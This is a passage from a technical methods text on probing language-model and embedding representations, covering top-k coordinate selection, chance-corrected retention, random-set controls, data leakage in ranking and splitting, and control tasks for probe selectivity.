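With a tolerance of one percentage point, the smallest listed k is 50 for both properties. With a tolerance of five points, it is still 50 for property A but only 1 for property B. The two properties have very different curves, which the one-point result alone would not show.

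The same dependence appears in the BERT results of Durrani and colleagues, who ran the search at two tolerances. Semantic tagging labels words by meaning, chunking splits a sentence into phrases, and CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed syntactic role.

| Task | Accuracy on all 9,984 | k at 0.5-point tolerance | Accuracy | k at 2-point tolerance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.04% | 400 | 95.86% | 250 | 93.70% |
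| Semantic tagging | 92.09% | 400 | 92.12% | 250 | 91.44% |
| Chunking | 95.01% | 1,000 | 94.99% | 600 | 93.53% |
| CCG supertagging | 92.16% | 1,500 | 92.36% | 698 | 91.73% |

For CCG supertagging, the looser tolerance cuts the set by more than half, from 1,500 coordinates to 698. The 698 coordinates lose only 0.43 points on the test data, which would have met the stricter tolerance, so 1,500 isn't the smallest set that meets it on these figures. Sampling noise makes this kind of result likely. With 2,000 test examples, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about half a point, which is as large as the stricter tolerance.

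Reporting accuracy for a range of k avoids most of these problems, since readers can choose their own tolerance and see how steeply accuracy rises with k. *NeuroActiSep* uses seven sizes, doubling from 4 to 256, which covers a wide range with few fits. Choosing the best k from the curve and reporting its test accuracy would introduce bias.

The curve also matters when comparing rankings, because a test at a single k could favor either method depending on the k chosen. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared L1 probe weights with difference of means on data where concepts were correlated with each other. Weights did better for very small k, but difference of means generally overtook them between k = 5 and k = 10. Antverg and Belinkov found a different pattern on multilingual BERT, where difference of means usually did worse.

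Curves can also fall as k grows. Adding a coordinate can't remove information, so a fall means the probe is overfitting or modelling the new coordinate badly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report, for each set, the best result from any of its subsets. The curve then never falls, but taking the maximum of several noisy results biases it slightly upward.

### Retained accuracy and chance

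Write A_k for accuracy on the top k coordinates and A_full for accuracy on all of them. Retained accuracy is A_k / A_full. Chance-corrected retention is

(A_k − chance) / (A_full − chance)

Suppose a probe for grammatical person gets 800 of 1,000 test words right using all the coordinates and 760 right using the top ten. Retained accuracy is 95%. If always answering "third person" gets 400 right, the full probe improves on chance by 400 words and the small one by 360, so chance-corrected retention is 90%. Other levels of chance would give very different results from the same two accuracies:

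| Chance | A_full | A_k | Retained accuracy | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 76% | 95% | 90% |
| 70% | 80% | 76% | 95% | 60% |
| 78% | 80% | 76% | 95% | −100% |

In the bottom row, the ten coordinates do worse than a fixed answer, yet they still "retain" 95% of the accuracy.

The corrected ratio is meaningless when the full probe scores close to chance. Suppose chance is 65%, the full probe scores 66% and the top-k probe scores 65.5%, again on 1,000 words. Chance-corrected retention is then 50%. Five more correct answers from the top-k probe would make it 100%, and five fewer would make it 0%. The standard error of each accuracy is about 15 words, so sampling noise alone could produce any of these values.

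In the Latin results of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 65% accuracy was no better than always giving the most common value. A probe with no coordinates would have retained nearly all of that accuracy. A researcher therefore has to show that the full vector contains a property before asking where it is located.

The correction also depends on the baseline used for chance. Dalvi and colleagues compared their probes with a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall. For English part-of-speech tagging, the table scored 91.6%, 1.9 points below the full probe on the translation model. The retrained probe on the top 10% of coordinates scored 89.1%, below the table, so using the table as the baseline gives a chance-corrected retention of −132%.

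Giving every word the same tag is a much weaker baseline than the lookup table. With the heaviest penalties, which push weights to zero, their probe scored 14.3%, presumably by doing this. Using that figure as chance gives a retention of 94%. Both calculations are correct. The 94% is the share of all tagging ability that survives, including what a word's identity alone provides, while the lookup-table baseline measures only what the vectors add beyond word identity. By that measure, the top 10% of coordinates add nothing.

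Researchers who study circuits use a ratio of the same form, called faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts a baseline from both the circuit's performance and the full model's. The baseline is the model's performance with every component replaced by its mean.

### Mutual information

Accuracy counts a barely correct answer the same as a confident one. Mutual information takes the probe's confidence into account. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate it as

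I = H(V) − average of [−log₂ p(correct label)]

H(V) is the entropy of the labels, the uncertainty in bits before seeing the vector. The average is over held-out words, and p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Dividing by H(V) normalises the score so that attributes with different numbers of labels can be compared. A score of 1 means the vector removes all uncertainty about the label.

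With two equally common labels, H(V) is one bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has an estimate of 0.85 bits, while one that always gives it 0.6 has an estimate of only 0.26 bits, even though both are 100% accurate. The measure also corrects for chance. If 65% of words have one value, a probe that ignores the vector and always assigns the two values probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 scores 65% accuracy but zero bits. For Latin, the normalised score was indeed roughly zero.

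When the probe gives a word's correct label a probability of 0.01, that word contributes 6.6 bits to the average loss, so a few confident mistakes can push the mutual information estimate below zero. A low estimate can therefore mean the probe is poorly calibrated, not that the coordinates lack information. Reporting accuracy alongside mutual information helps distinguish the two cases.

### Three early studies and what changed

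Dalvi and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 sentences and tested them on 4,000. They ran the restriction test both ways, on the top and bottom of each ranking. These are some of their accuracies with 10% of the coordinates:

| Task and model | All | Masked, top | Masked, bottom | Retrained, top | Retrained, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech, translation | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
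| English semantic tags, translation | 90.1% | 51.5% | 16.3% | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| German part of speech, translation | 93.6% | 65.9% | 15.7% | 91.4% | 77.1% |
| German part of speech, language model | 92.3% | 39.7% | 16.7% | 87.2% | 41.7% |

They took the large gap between the top and bottom coordinates under masking as confirmation of the ranking. In the first row that gap is 54 points, but retraining reduces it to 8.5, so most of the apparent difference between the best and worst coordinates came from the old probe's weights. The paper concluded more cautiously from retraining that the information is spread across the vector, with more of it in the higher-ranked coordinates.

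The German language model is an exception, with a gap of 45.5 points even after retraining. Dalvi and colleagues suggested that language models might distribute information less than translation models, but noted that their language model processed text in only one direction, while the translation model processed it in both. The one-directional model probably also had fewer coordinates, so the top 10% would be a smaller set.

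In 2020, Durrani and colleagues extended the method to four pre-trained models, including BERT. They kept 20% of the coordinates and set the rest to zero in the trained probe. On part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the probe scored 90.16% with the top 20%, 28.45% with a random 20% and 16.86% with the bottom 20%. On CCG supertagging, the scores were much closer together, at 75.13%, 71.11% and 59.13%. Durrani and colleagues took the high random score as a sign that complex syntactic information is more widely distributed. The ranking had another advantage, because the penalty search favored a wide gap between the top and bottom scores.

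Their minimal sets, which used retraining, show how much masking had lowered accuracy. The top 400 coordinates reached 95.86% on part-of-speech tagging, well above the 90.16% from nearly 2,000 coordinates under masking. Random coordinates reached only 28.45%, but that gap alone doesn't show that the top 400 were special.

Durrani and colleagues undermined that conclusion in 2022 by retraining on random coordinates as well. A random 5% of BERT's coordinates scored 94.12% on the same task, compared with 95.92% for the top 5%. The group now concluded that many subsets of the network's coordinates carry the same information. Small sets were still sufficient, as the earlier paper had found, but the low score for random coordinates under masking was no longer evidence that they lacked the information.

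Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used greedy selection with a Gaussian probe to choose up to 50 coordinates for each grammatical attribute in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of multilingual BERT's 768 coordinates captured a reasonable amount of the information, compared with about 10 for fastText, an older set of word embeddings. With two coordinates, fastText's normalised mutual information averaged 0.306, about twice BERT's, but its lead shrank to 0.053 with 50 coordinates. Accuracy with 50 coordinates was close to accuracy with the full vector.

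The figure of 35 is an average over many languages and attributes, and marks roughly where further coordinates bring diminishing returns. A stricter or looser standard for "reasonable" would change it. It also depends on the probe, as Antverg and Belinkov showed the following year. Earlier studies had used the same probe to rank the coordinates and to test the ranking, so a good score could come from a good ranking or from a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov paired each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, and retrained the probes for each k.

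They did this in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In almost half, the curves looked as expected, with every top-first ranking above random order and every reversed ranking below it. In the others, one type of probe, sometimes the Gaussian and sometimes the linear, did so much better that, for at least some values of k, it could beat the other type's top coordinates even with a random or reversed ranking. A different probe could therefore need noticeably more or fewer than 35 coordinates to extract the same information from the same model.

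## Comparing with random, low-ranked and unrelated coordinates

Suppose a probe retrained on the top 30 of an embedding's 768 coordinates predicts tense with 95% accuracy. Those 30 coordinates might hold nearly all the embedding's information about tense, or any other 30 might do just as well. To find out which, a researcher has to run the same test on other sets of 30, usually random sets, the lowest-ranked coordinates, and the top-ranked coordinates for some other property.

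### Even spread and five carriers

A toy model shows how different the two situations are. Half the sentences are in the present tense and half in the past. Within each tense, every coordinate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. Its mean is δ in present-tense sentences and −δ in past-tense ones. If k coordinates share the same δ, the best probe simply adds them up. The total averages kδ or −kδ and has a standard deviation of √k, so the probe's accuracy is

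Φ(kδ / √k) = Φ(δ√k)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

In the even-spread version, δ is 0.3 for all 768 coordinates. One coordinate gives an accuracy of 62%, any 30 give Φ(1.64), or 95%, and all 768 give almost 100%. Any 30 coordinates therefore have a retained accuracy of 95% and a chance-corrected retention of 90%, even though the property isn't localised at all.

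In the five-carrier version, five coordinates have a δ of 0.75 and the other 763 have a δ of zero. The five carriers alone give an accuracy of Φ(0.75 × √5), again about 95%. A random set of 30 coordinates contains no carriers 82% of the time, which gives 50% accuracy. It contains exactly one carrier 17% of the time, which gives 77%. To match the top set, a random set would need all five carriers, which happens about once in 15 million draws.

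The top 30 coordinates score 95% whether the property is spread evenly or carried by only five coordinates. Random sets distinguish the two cases because they also score 95% in the first but usually score 50% in the second.

The sets being compared must be the same size. In the even-spread version, 10 coordinates give 83%, 30 give 95% and 60 give 99%. A researcher who compared the top 30 with a random 10 would find a 12-point gap caused entirely by the difference in set size.

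### Why the lowest-ranked coordinates are an easy opponent

Many studies compare the top of a ranking with the bottom, as Dalvi and colleagues did. A large gap shows that the ranking contains some information about the property, but not that the property is localised. We can see this in a third version of the toy model, where δ rises in equal steps from 0 for the weakest coordinate to 0.6 for the strongest. When coordinates have different values of δ, the best probe weights each one by its δ, and its accuracy is Φ(√(sum of δ²)).

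| Version | Top 30 | Random 30 | Lowest 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Uneven spread, δ from 0 to 0.6 | 99.9% | about 97% | 53% |
| Five carriers | 95% | usually 50% | 50% |

In the uneven version, hundreds of coordinates carry tense and almost any 30 of them are enough. Yet the top set scores 47 points higher than the lowest-ranked set, a slightly larger gap than in the five-carrier version. This is because ranking puts the few useless coordinates at the bottom, so the top set is compared with the worst set available.

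*NeuroActiSep* ranked the neurons of three language models by how well each neuron separated true answers from false ones, then trained linear probes on several thousand neurons at a time. The figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Neurons available to the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
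| High variance, low score | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked neurons in all three models, which weakens the apparent evidence from the first two rows that the top-ranked neurons are special. The top-ranked sets fell roughly two to five standard deviations below the random average, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A plausible reason is that neurons carrying the same information can fill many of the top places in a ranking by difference of means, while a random set is more varied. The researchers suspect that many high-ranking neurons in the later layers overlap in this way.

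Low variance could also explain why the lowest-ranked neurons did poorly. A neuron whose value hardly changes from one question to the next will have a low score and be of little use to a probe, whatever the property. To test this, the researchers built a set from neurons in the upper half for variance but the lower half for score (third row of the table). These did better than the lowest-ranked neurons, which suggests that low variance was part of the problem. The linear probes may have made this worse, because they used an L2 penalty on unscaled values.

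### Running the random-set control

The control has three steps.

1. Draw R random sets of k coordinates from the pool that the ranking covered. Take the same number from each layer as in the selected set and, if possible, match the variance of their values.
2. Retrain a probe on each set, with the same training data, penalty search and test data as for the selected set. Masking would put the random sets at a disadvantage, as it did in BERT.
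3. Report the distribution of the random sets' accuracies next to the accuracy of the selected set, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random sets at least as good) / (R + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the selected set as one of the draws. If the ranking were no better than chance, the selected set would be equally likely to take any place among the R + 1 sets, so it would come first with probability 1/(R + 1). With R = 250, the smallest possible p is 1/251, or about 0.004. If three random sets match or beat the selected one, p is 4/251, or about 0.016.

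A researcher who makes many comparisons needs more random sets. Testing seven set sizes on three models and two datasets makes 42 comparisons. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With 250 random sets, even a selected set that beat every random one would have a corrected p-value of 0.17. The researcher would need at least 839 random sets for any of the 42 results to reach 0.05.

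A small p-value also doesn't mean a large advantage. Suppose the values of δ in the even-spread model vary slightly, from 0.28 to 0.32. The top 30 coordinates then score 96%, while random sets score 95%, varying by only about a tenth of a point. On a large enough test set, the top 30 would beat all 250 random sets, giving a p-value of 0.004. The top-ranked coordinates are the best ones, but they score only one point higher than a random set. Results therefore need to include the size of the gap alongside the p-value.

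### Matching by layer and by variance

When the ranking covers a whole model, it matters that random sets match the selected set by layer. In *NeuroActiSep*, most of the selected neurons came from the upper layers, and probes found little sign of upcoming errors in the lower ones. If random sets come equally from all layers, the selected set could do better just because more of its neurons come from the upper layers, and any neurons from those layers might have done as well. Taking as many random neurons from each layer as the selected set has there removes this advantage.

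Ranking coordinates by an unstandardised difference of means tends to favour those with large values, so the selected set may differ from a random one in scale as well as in information. Matching the random set to the selected one by variance addresses this. One way is to sort all the coordinates into ten bands by variance and draw as many at random from each band as the selected set has in that band.

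The variance should be measured within each class. In the five-carrier model, each carrier has a variance of 1 within each tense but 1.56 across all sentences, because the gap between the two means adds to it. The other coordinates all have a variance of 1. Matching on overall variance would leave only the carriers to draw from, so the "random" sets would do as well as the selected one.

Some random sets drawn from the whole pool will include a few of the selected coordinates. This is correct for the p-value, which treats the selected set as one possible draw. With 30 coordinates out of 768, a random set shares only about one with the top 30 on average. With 256 out of 768, it shares about 85 with the top 256, so the two accuracies will be close partly because the sets overlap. Excluding the selected coordinates from the draw would instead test whether other coordinates also carry the property.

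### Coordinates ranked for another property

A selected set can beat every random set and still have no special connection to the property, because some coordinates may be useful for predicting almost anything. Ranking coordinates for tense would find them, and so would ranking for negation or sentence length.

Suppose 30 of 768 coordinates carry both tense and negation, and the rest carry neither. The present tense raises the mean of all 30 by 0.3, and the past tense lowers it by 0.3. Negation raises the mean of half of them by 0.3 and lowers that of the other half by 0.3, while its absence does the reverse. A tense probe that adds up the 30 coordinates scores 95%, because the effects of negation on the two halves cancel out. A negation probe that subtracts one half from the other cancels out tense and also scores 95%. A random set of 30 contains about one of these coordinates on average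 and scores about 60% on either property.

The random-set control would give the smallest possible p-value for tense, but calling the top 30 coordinates "tense coordinates" would still be misleading because they are also the top 30 for negation. To detect this, the researcher ranks the coordinates for negation, takes the top k, and retrains a probe on them to predict tense. If this probe does as well as one trained on the coordinates ranked for tense, the selected set is generally informative rather than specific to tense.

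The two properties must be independent in the data. If most of the negated sentences are also in the past tense, a ranking for negation will also pick up tense coordinates, and the two sets will look more alike than they are. Using equal numbers of sentences for each combination of tense and negation avoids this. It also helps to test several other properties, since any one of them might happen to share coordinates with tense.

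This comparison complements the random-set control. *NeuroActiSep* did not include a comparison with neurons ranked for another property, so the neurons it selected could be specific to factual errors or useful for predicting many things about a question.

### How well random coordinates do in practice

Random sets have done well in many kinds of model. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers, which also turn each input into a vector. For each set size, they drew five random sets of neurons and trained a linear probe on each. For the ResNet50 model, a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. The five sets gave very similar results, so no particular neurons seemed to be needed. The researchers call this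 diffused redundancy.

They measured it by the largest share of neurons they could discard at random while keeping, on average, 90% of the full layer's accuracy. That share depended heavily on the task. For ResNet50, it was 90% on CIFAR10 but only 20% on a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. They suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons. They also warn that discarding neurons can widen the differences in accuracy between classes, so an average close to the full layer's may hide large losses on a few classes.

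Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, compared top-ranked, random and lowest-ranked neurons in RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They retrained the probe for each set on a chunking task. The choice of neurons made very little difference, and 20 to 30% of the neurons were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Since even the lowest-ranked neurons did well, this result is close to the even-spread model.

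In Arps and colleagues' other task, probes had to name the smallest phrase containing two given words, using the two words' vectors joined together. A random set of neurons sometimes beat the same number of top-ranked ones. This suggests a problem with the ranking, which they say does not work well on joined vectors, possibly because the top-ranked neurons come disproportionately from one word's vector. Probes scored 66.5% with only the left word's vector, 40.8% with only the right word's, and over 80% with both. A random set takes roughly equal numbers of neurons from each word, so a fair comparison might need to match the sets by word as well as by layer.

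Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested random sets on a larger scale, with six embedding models, 14 search tasks and 12 classification tasks. They removed coordinates at random, repeating each removal ten times, and found that removing half of them reduced performance by less than 10%. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work found minimal impact until at least 70% of the coordinates were removed.

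A small average loss from removing half the coordinates is weaker evidence than it seems that the property is spread evenly across them. In the five-carrier model, a random half contains two or three of the carriers on average, and its accuracy averages about 86%, which is 90% of the full 95%. But individual draws would range from 50% with no carriers to 95% with all five, with a standard deviation of about eight points. Takeshita and colleagues found only small differences between their ten draws, which is stronger evidence than the average loss that performance didn't depend on a handful of coordinates.

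They also removed the coordinates one at a time. In E5-large, removing any one of 430 out of 1,024 coordinates slightly improved the average classification score. They propose that random removal does little harm because it takes out harmful coordinates along with helpful ones. However, each of these changes was smaller than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the 430 may only appear harmful by chance. One would also expect effects this small if the information were spread over the whole vector.

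### Eight coordinates out of 3,584

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, tested embedding models that take an instruction along with the text. They kept only the first few coordinates of each vector, without ranking them. They then repeated the test with randomly chosen coordinates for one model, gte-Qwen2, whose vectors have 3,584 coordinates. For the classification tasks, which included judging whether reviews were positive and whether comments were toxic, they trained a new probe each time. For the search tasks, they compared the vectors directly.

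| Coordinates kept | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | All 3,584 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, first | 76.34 | 85.73 | 87.16 | 86.85 | 87.15 |
| Classification, random | 72.87 | 85.42 | 86.79 | 86.79 | |
| Search, first | 0.39 | 4.78 | 41.43 | 62.17 | 69.22 |
| Search, random | 0.34 | 5.02 | 40.41 | 61.80 | |

Keeping only eight coordinates, about 0.2% of the vector, preserved 98% of the classification score, whether they were the first eight or a random eight. A study that ranked these coordinates and reported 98% retained accuracy for its top eight would therefore not have shown that those eight were special. With two coordinates, the first two scored 3.5 points higher than a random two. That difference is hard to interpret because the researchers used only one random selection per task, fixed in advance, and had no distribution of random scores to compare it with.

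The instructions probably explain much of this. Each named the task, such as classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, so much of the vector could encode that one distinction. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions needed to capture their main structure. For gte-Qwen2 it was about 22 with classification instructions, compared with 32 to 36 with search instructions. They conclude that the classification vectors are more redundant. E5-large, which takes only a short fixed prefix, didn't show the same effect, and its classification score fell steadily as they removed coordinates.

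Takeshita and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the cause. They tested two models at several points in training and found no strong relationship between how evenly the vectors filled the available space and the effect of removing half the coordinates. The two results may not conflict. Tsukagoshi and Sasano compared different tasks and instructions and cut the vectors to a few coordinates, where performance varied widely. In Takeshita and colleagues' experiment, one of the two models kept about 98% to 102% of its performance at every point, which left very little variation for any measure to explain.

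Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough*, confirmed the classification results on five models, including newer ones, while also storing each coordinate with fewer bits. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the average classification score fell only from 89.51 to 88.62 when the vectors took up 1/1,024 of their original space. Search was again much more sensitive to this compression. These experiments kept the first coordinates. Two of the five models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, used Matryoshka representation learning, which trains the first part of a vector to work well on its own, so their success with the first coordinates doesn't show that others would do as well. Tsukagoshi and Sasano had run their random comparison to rule out this explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that random sets of coordinates also did well in image models trained this way, so training that deliberately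 favours some coordinates can still leave the information in the others.

### Why the advantage shrinks as sets grow

Real properties may fall between the even-spread and five-carrier models. Suppose five coordinates have a δ of 0.75 and the other 763 each have a δ of 0.1. The five stand out, but the other 763 together also carry a lot of information.

| k | Top k | Typical random k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
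| 5 | 95% | 59% | 36 points |
| 30 | 96% | 71% | 25 points |
| 256 | 99% | 96–97% | 2–3 points |

With 256 coordinates, a random set does nearly as well as the top set, partly because it usually includes one or two of the five special coordinates and partly because so many weak signals add up. It is useful to run the control at several sizes because a researcher who tested only k = 256 could miss the five, while testing only k = 5 could lead to the wrong conclusion that the other coordinates hold almost nothing.

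*NeuroActiSep* compared its selected neurons with 250 random sets at each of seven sizes from 4 to 256, matched by layer. The researchers chose the neurons using one collection of facts, then trained and tested the probes on two others. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for all three models at every size, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. A probe using only 16 selected neurons did better than one trained on the last layer's full output vector. The models have hundreds of thousands of neurons of this kind, so the random sets can have included very few of the selected ones. The advantage must therefore shrink in larger sets mainly because other neurons also carry useful information.

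The results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, were less consistent. For Mistral, the selected neurons did better than the random average up to 64 neurons. For Llama, they did slightly better up to 128, and for Qwen they didn't do better at any size. The accuracies are also less precise than those on TriviaQA, because TruthfulQA has 817 questions and TriviaQA supplied 10,000 test questions.

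The study reports the mean and standard deviation of the random sets' accuracies but no p-values. Beating the mean is weak evidence, since about half of all random sets do it. If the random accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, about 16% of random sets would still score higher than a selected set one standard deviation above the mean. Counting how many of the 250 random sets matched or beat the selected one would have required no further experiments.

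## When the accuracy comes from the probe or the data split

If researchers rank the coordinates on the same sentences they later use to score the probe, the selected set can beat every random set even when the embedding contains no information about the property. The random-set control can't detect this mistake or several other problems with the data and the probe.

### Ten coordinates of pure noise

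Suppose a researcher has 100 present-tense and 100 past-tense sentences, but a bug has replaced each embedding with 768 random draws from a standard normal distribution. The researcher uses all 200 sentences to rank the coordinates by the difference between their present-tense and past-tense means, then keeps the top ten.

1. The average of 100 such numbers has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.1414.
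2. Ten coordinates out of 768 is 1.3%. The most extreme 1.3% of values in a normal distribution are on average 2.81 standard deviations from zero. The ten selected coordinates therefore have an average gap of about 2.81 × 0.1414 = 0.397 between the tenses, purely by chance.
3. Half of that gap is the δ of the earlier toy model, 0.198. A probe that adds up the ten coordinates, with their signs flipped where necessary, scores Φ(0.198 × √10) = Φ(0.626), or about 73%.

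On fresh sentences the gaps disappear and the same probe scores 50%.

Cross-validation doesn't fix this if the coordinates were ranked on all the data first. It trains a probe on most of the data, tests it on the remaining part (a fold), and repeats until each part has been the test fold. The sentences in each test fold were already used to choose the ten coordinates, so on average they show the same gap of 0.397, and the score stays at about 73%. Random sets of ten coordinates would score about 50%, so the selected set would beat practically all of them and get the smallest possible p-value.

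The bias grows with the number of coordinates searched and the number kept, and shrinks with more data. All the embeddings in this table are still noise:

| Coordinates searched | Sentences per tense | k | Accuracy on the reused sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 100 | 10 | 73% |
| 768 | 100 | 50 | 87% |
| 9,984 | 100 | 10 | 79% |
| 768 | 1,000 | 10 | 58% |

Gene expression researchers met this problem early because their datasets often have tens of patients and tens of thousands of measurements per patient. In 2002, Ambroise and McLachlan showed that choosing genes on the full labelled dataset before cross-validation can make random data look highly predictive. Some years later, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* still found this bias in a fairly large number of publications.

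Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured how much ranking features before splitting the data can inflate accuracy. They used blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without, with 22,277 gene-expression measurements per sample. Ranking the measurements on all 59 people before splitting gave an AUC of 0.998, while repeating the ranking inside each training fold gave 0.711. When they ranked by variance, which ignores the diagnosis, ranking before or after splitting made no difference. The inflation therefore came from using the test set's diagnoses in the ranking.

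### Rank, choose k, then test once

Researchers can avoid this problem by ranking the coordinates on training data only, choosing k and the penalties on validation data, and scoring the final probe once on test data. If they have too little data for three parts, they can use nested cross-validation. For each outer fold, they rank the coordinates and choose k using only the other folds, which they split again, and then score the result on the outer fold. Datta and Miranda Soberanis, for example, tuned their penalties with three-fold cross-validation inside each training fold.

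Each outer fold may select different coordinates. As *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out, the result is then a score for the selection procedure. A claim about one particular set of ten coordinates requires a separate test set.

Choosing k on the test data causes a milder bias, even if the ranking used only training data. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* explains that choosing the best subset is part of training, so the data used for that choice can't also provide the final score. If seven unrelated probes are all guessing and each is scored on 200 sentences, each accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the best of the seven averages about 55%. Probes on growing top-k sets make similar mistakes, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

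*ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the sparse-autoencoder features that match a concept in images, chooses the smallest k that reaches 95% of the full probe's accuracy on held-out data. This is a reasonable use of held-out data, but an unbiased estimate of accuracy at the chosen k would require a third set of images.

To check for a leak, a researcher can shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again, including the ranking. If there is no leak, accuracy should drop to chance. In the noise example, it would stay at about 73%.

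### Pairs on both sides of the split

Many studies use pairs of sentences like "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly", which differ only in the property of interest. If a researcher puts a random 80% of the sentences in the training set, about 80% of the test sentences will have their partner in it. For each of these, the probe will have trained on almost the same sentence with the opposite label, which can push its accuracy below chance.

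Suppose a positive score means "present", and the probe gives the training sentence "The river flows swiftly" a score of 1, with 0.3 coming from tense and 0.7 from the rest of the sentence, such as the word "river". Its past-tense partner in the test set has the same content, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the probe wrongly classifies it as present. The partner gets the right label only if tense contributes more than half of the training sentence's score.

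Content can contribute so much because a linear probe with 768 weights can fit a few hundred training sentences by their content alone. An idealised case shows when this happens. Let tense move each vector a distance t one way or the other along a single direction. Let each pair's shared content be a vector of length c, at right angles to the tense direction and to every other pair's content. The researcher trains on one sentence from each of n pairs, half in each tense, and tests on the partners. If the probe uses the smallest weights that fit every training label exactly, tense contributes this share of each training score:

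n t² / (c² + n t²)

With c = 10, t = 1 and 50 pairs, the share is 50/150, or one third, so the probe gets every partner wrong and scores 0%. With 200 pairs, the share is two thirds, and the probe scores 100%. The embeddings encode tense equally clearly in both cases.

Keeping pairs together solves the problem even with 50 pairs. When both members of a pair are in the training set, the probe can't use their shared content to give them opposite labels, so it has to use tense. It then correctly classifies every sentence from new pairs. Real embeddings are messier, so their scores fall between these extremes.

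Splitting pairs between the training and test sets can also distort retained accuracy. A probe on ten coordinates is much less able to fit content than a probe on 768, so splitting pairs will usually harm the full probe more. If the full probe scores 60% and the top ten coordinates score 75%, retained accuracy is 75/60, or 125%. With chance at 50%, chance-corrected retention is (75 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 250%. Retention well above 100% is a reason to check the split.

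A score clearly below chance is the more obvious warning sign. On 200 test sentences, half in each tense, 40% is almost three standard errors below 50%. However, leaving out one sentence at a time can also produce low scores. With 100 sentences in each tense, removing a present-tense sentence makes "past" the more common label in the training set, so a probe that has learned nothing will predict "past" and be wrong every time. Folds with equal numbers of each label prevent this.

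Near-copies with the same label cause the opposite error, because recognising the copy gives the right answer. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found this in voice recordings, with several from each person. Detection of Parkinson's disease fell from an AUC of 0.892 to 0.780 when they split the data by person instead of by recording. They also predicted symptom severity in a second dataset, with about 140 recordings per person. There, splitting by person reduced the share of variance explained from 0.105 to −0.037, which is worse than always predicting the average.

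The solution in both cases is to give every group of related items an identifier and keep each group on one side of every split, including the splits used to choose k. The right group depends on the data:

- For sentence pairs it is the pair, or the template if the researcher generated many sentences from one pattern.
- *ESSI* splits by image, because several of its data points can come from the same image.
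- Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed activations from the reasoning steps that models write before answering. They split by question, because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

*Model validation in machine learning* warns that nested cross-validation won't help if the outer split puts related items in both the training and test sets. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, shuffling the rows before using GroupKFold doesn't produce a new random split, so researchers who want repeated splits may get less variation than they expect. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used StratifiedGroupKFold with explicit shuffling instead.

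### Probes that memorise words

Even with a clean split, a probe can do well by memorising which label goes with which word. The word "river" is almost always a noun, so a probe that recognises the word can tag its part of speech without any information about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise.

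Their control task gives every distinct word a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, drawn in proportion to how common each tag is. The word keeps that label in every context. For example, "river" might always be labelled a verb and "swiftly" a preposition. No linguistic rule connects the words to these labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label and can do no better than chance on words that never appeared in training.

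Subtracting the control accuracy from the accuracy on real tags gives the probe's selectivity, as in these results for ELMo, an earlier language model:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a large hidden layer is much better at learning arbitrary ones. Its extra 0.1 points could easily come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Stronger L2 penalties and, for part-of-speech tagging, smaller training sets could also help, but dropout did not reliably help.

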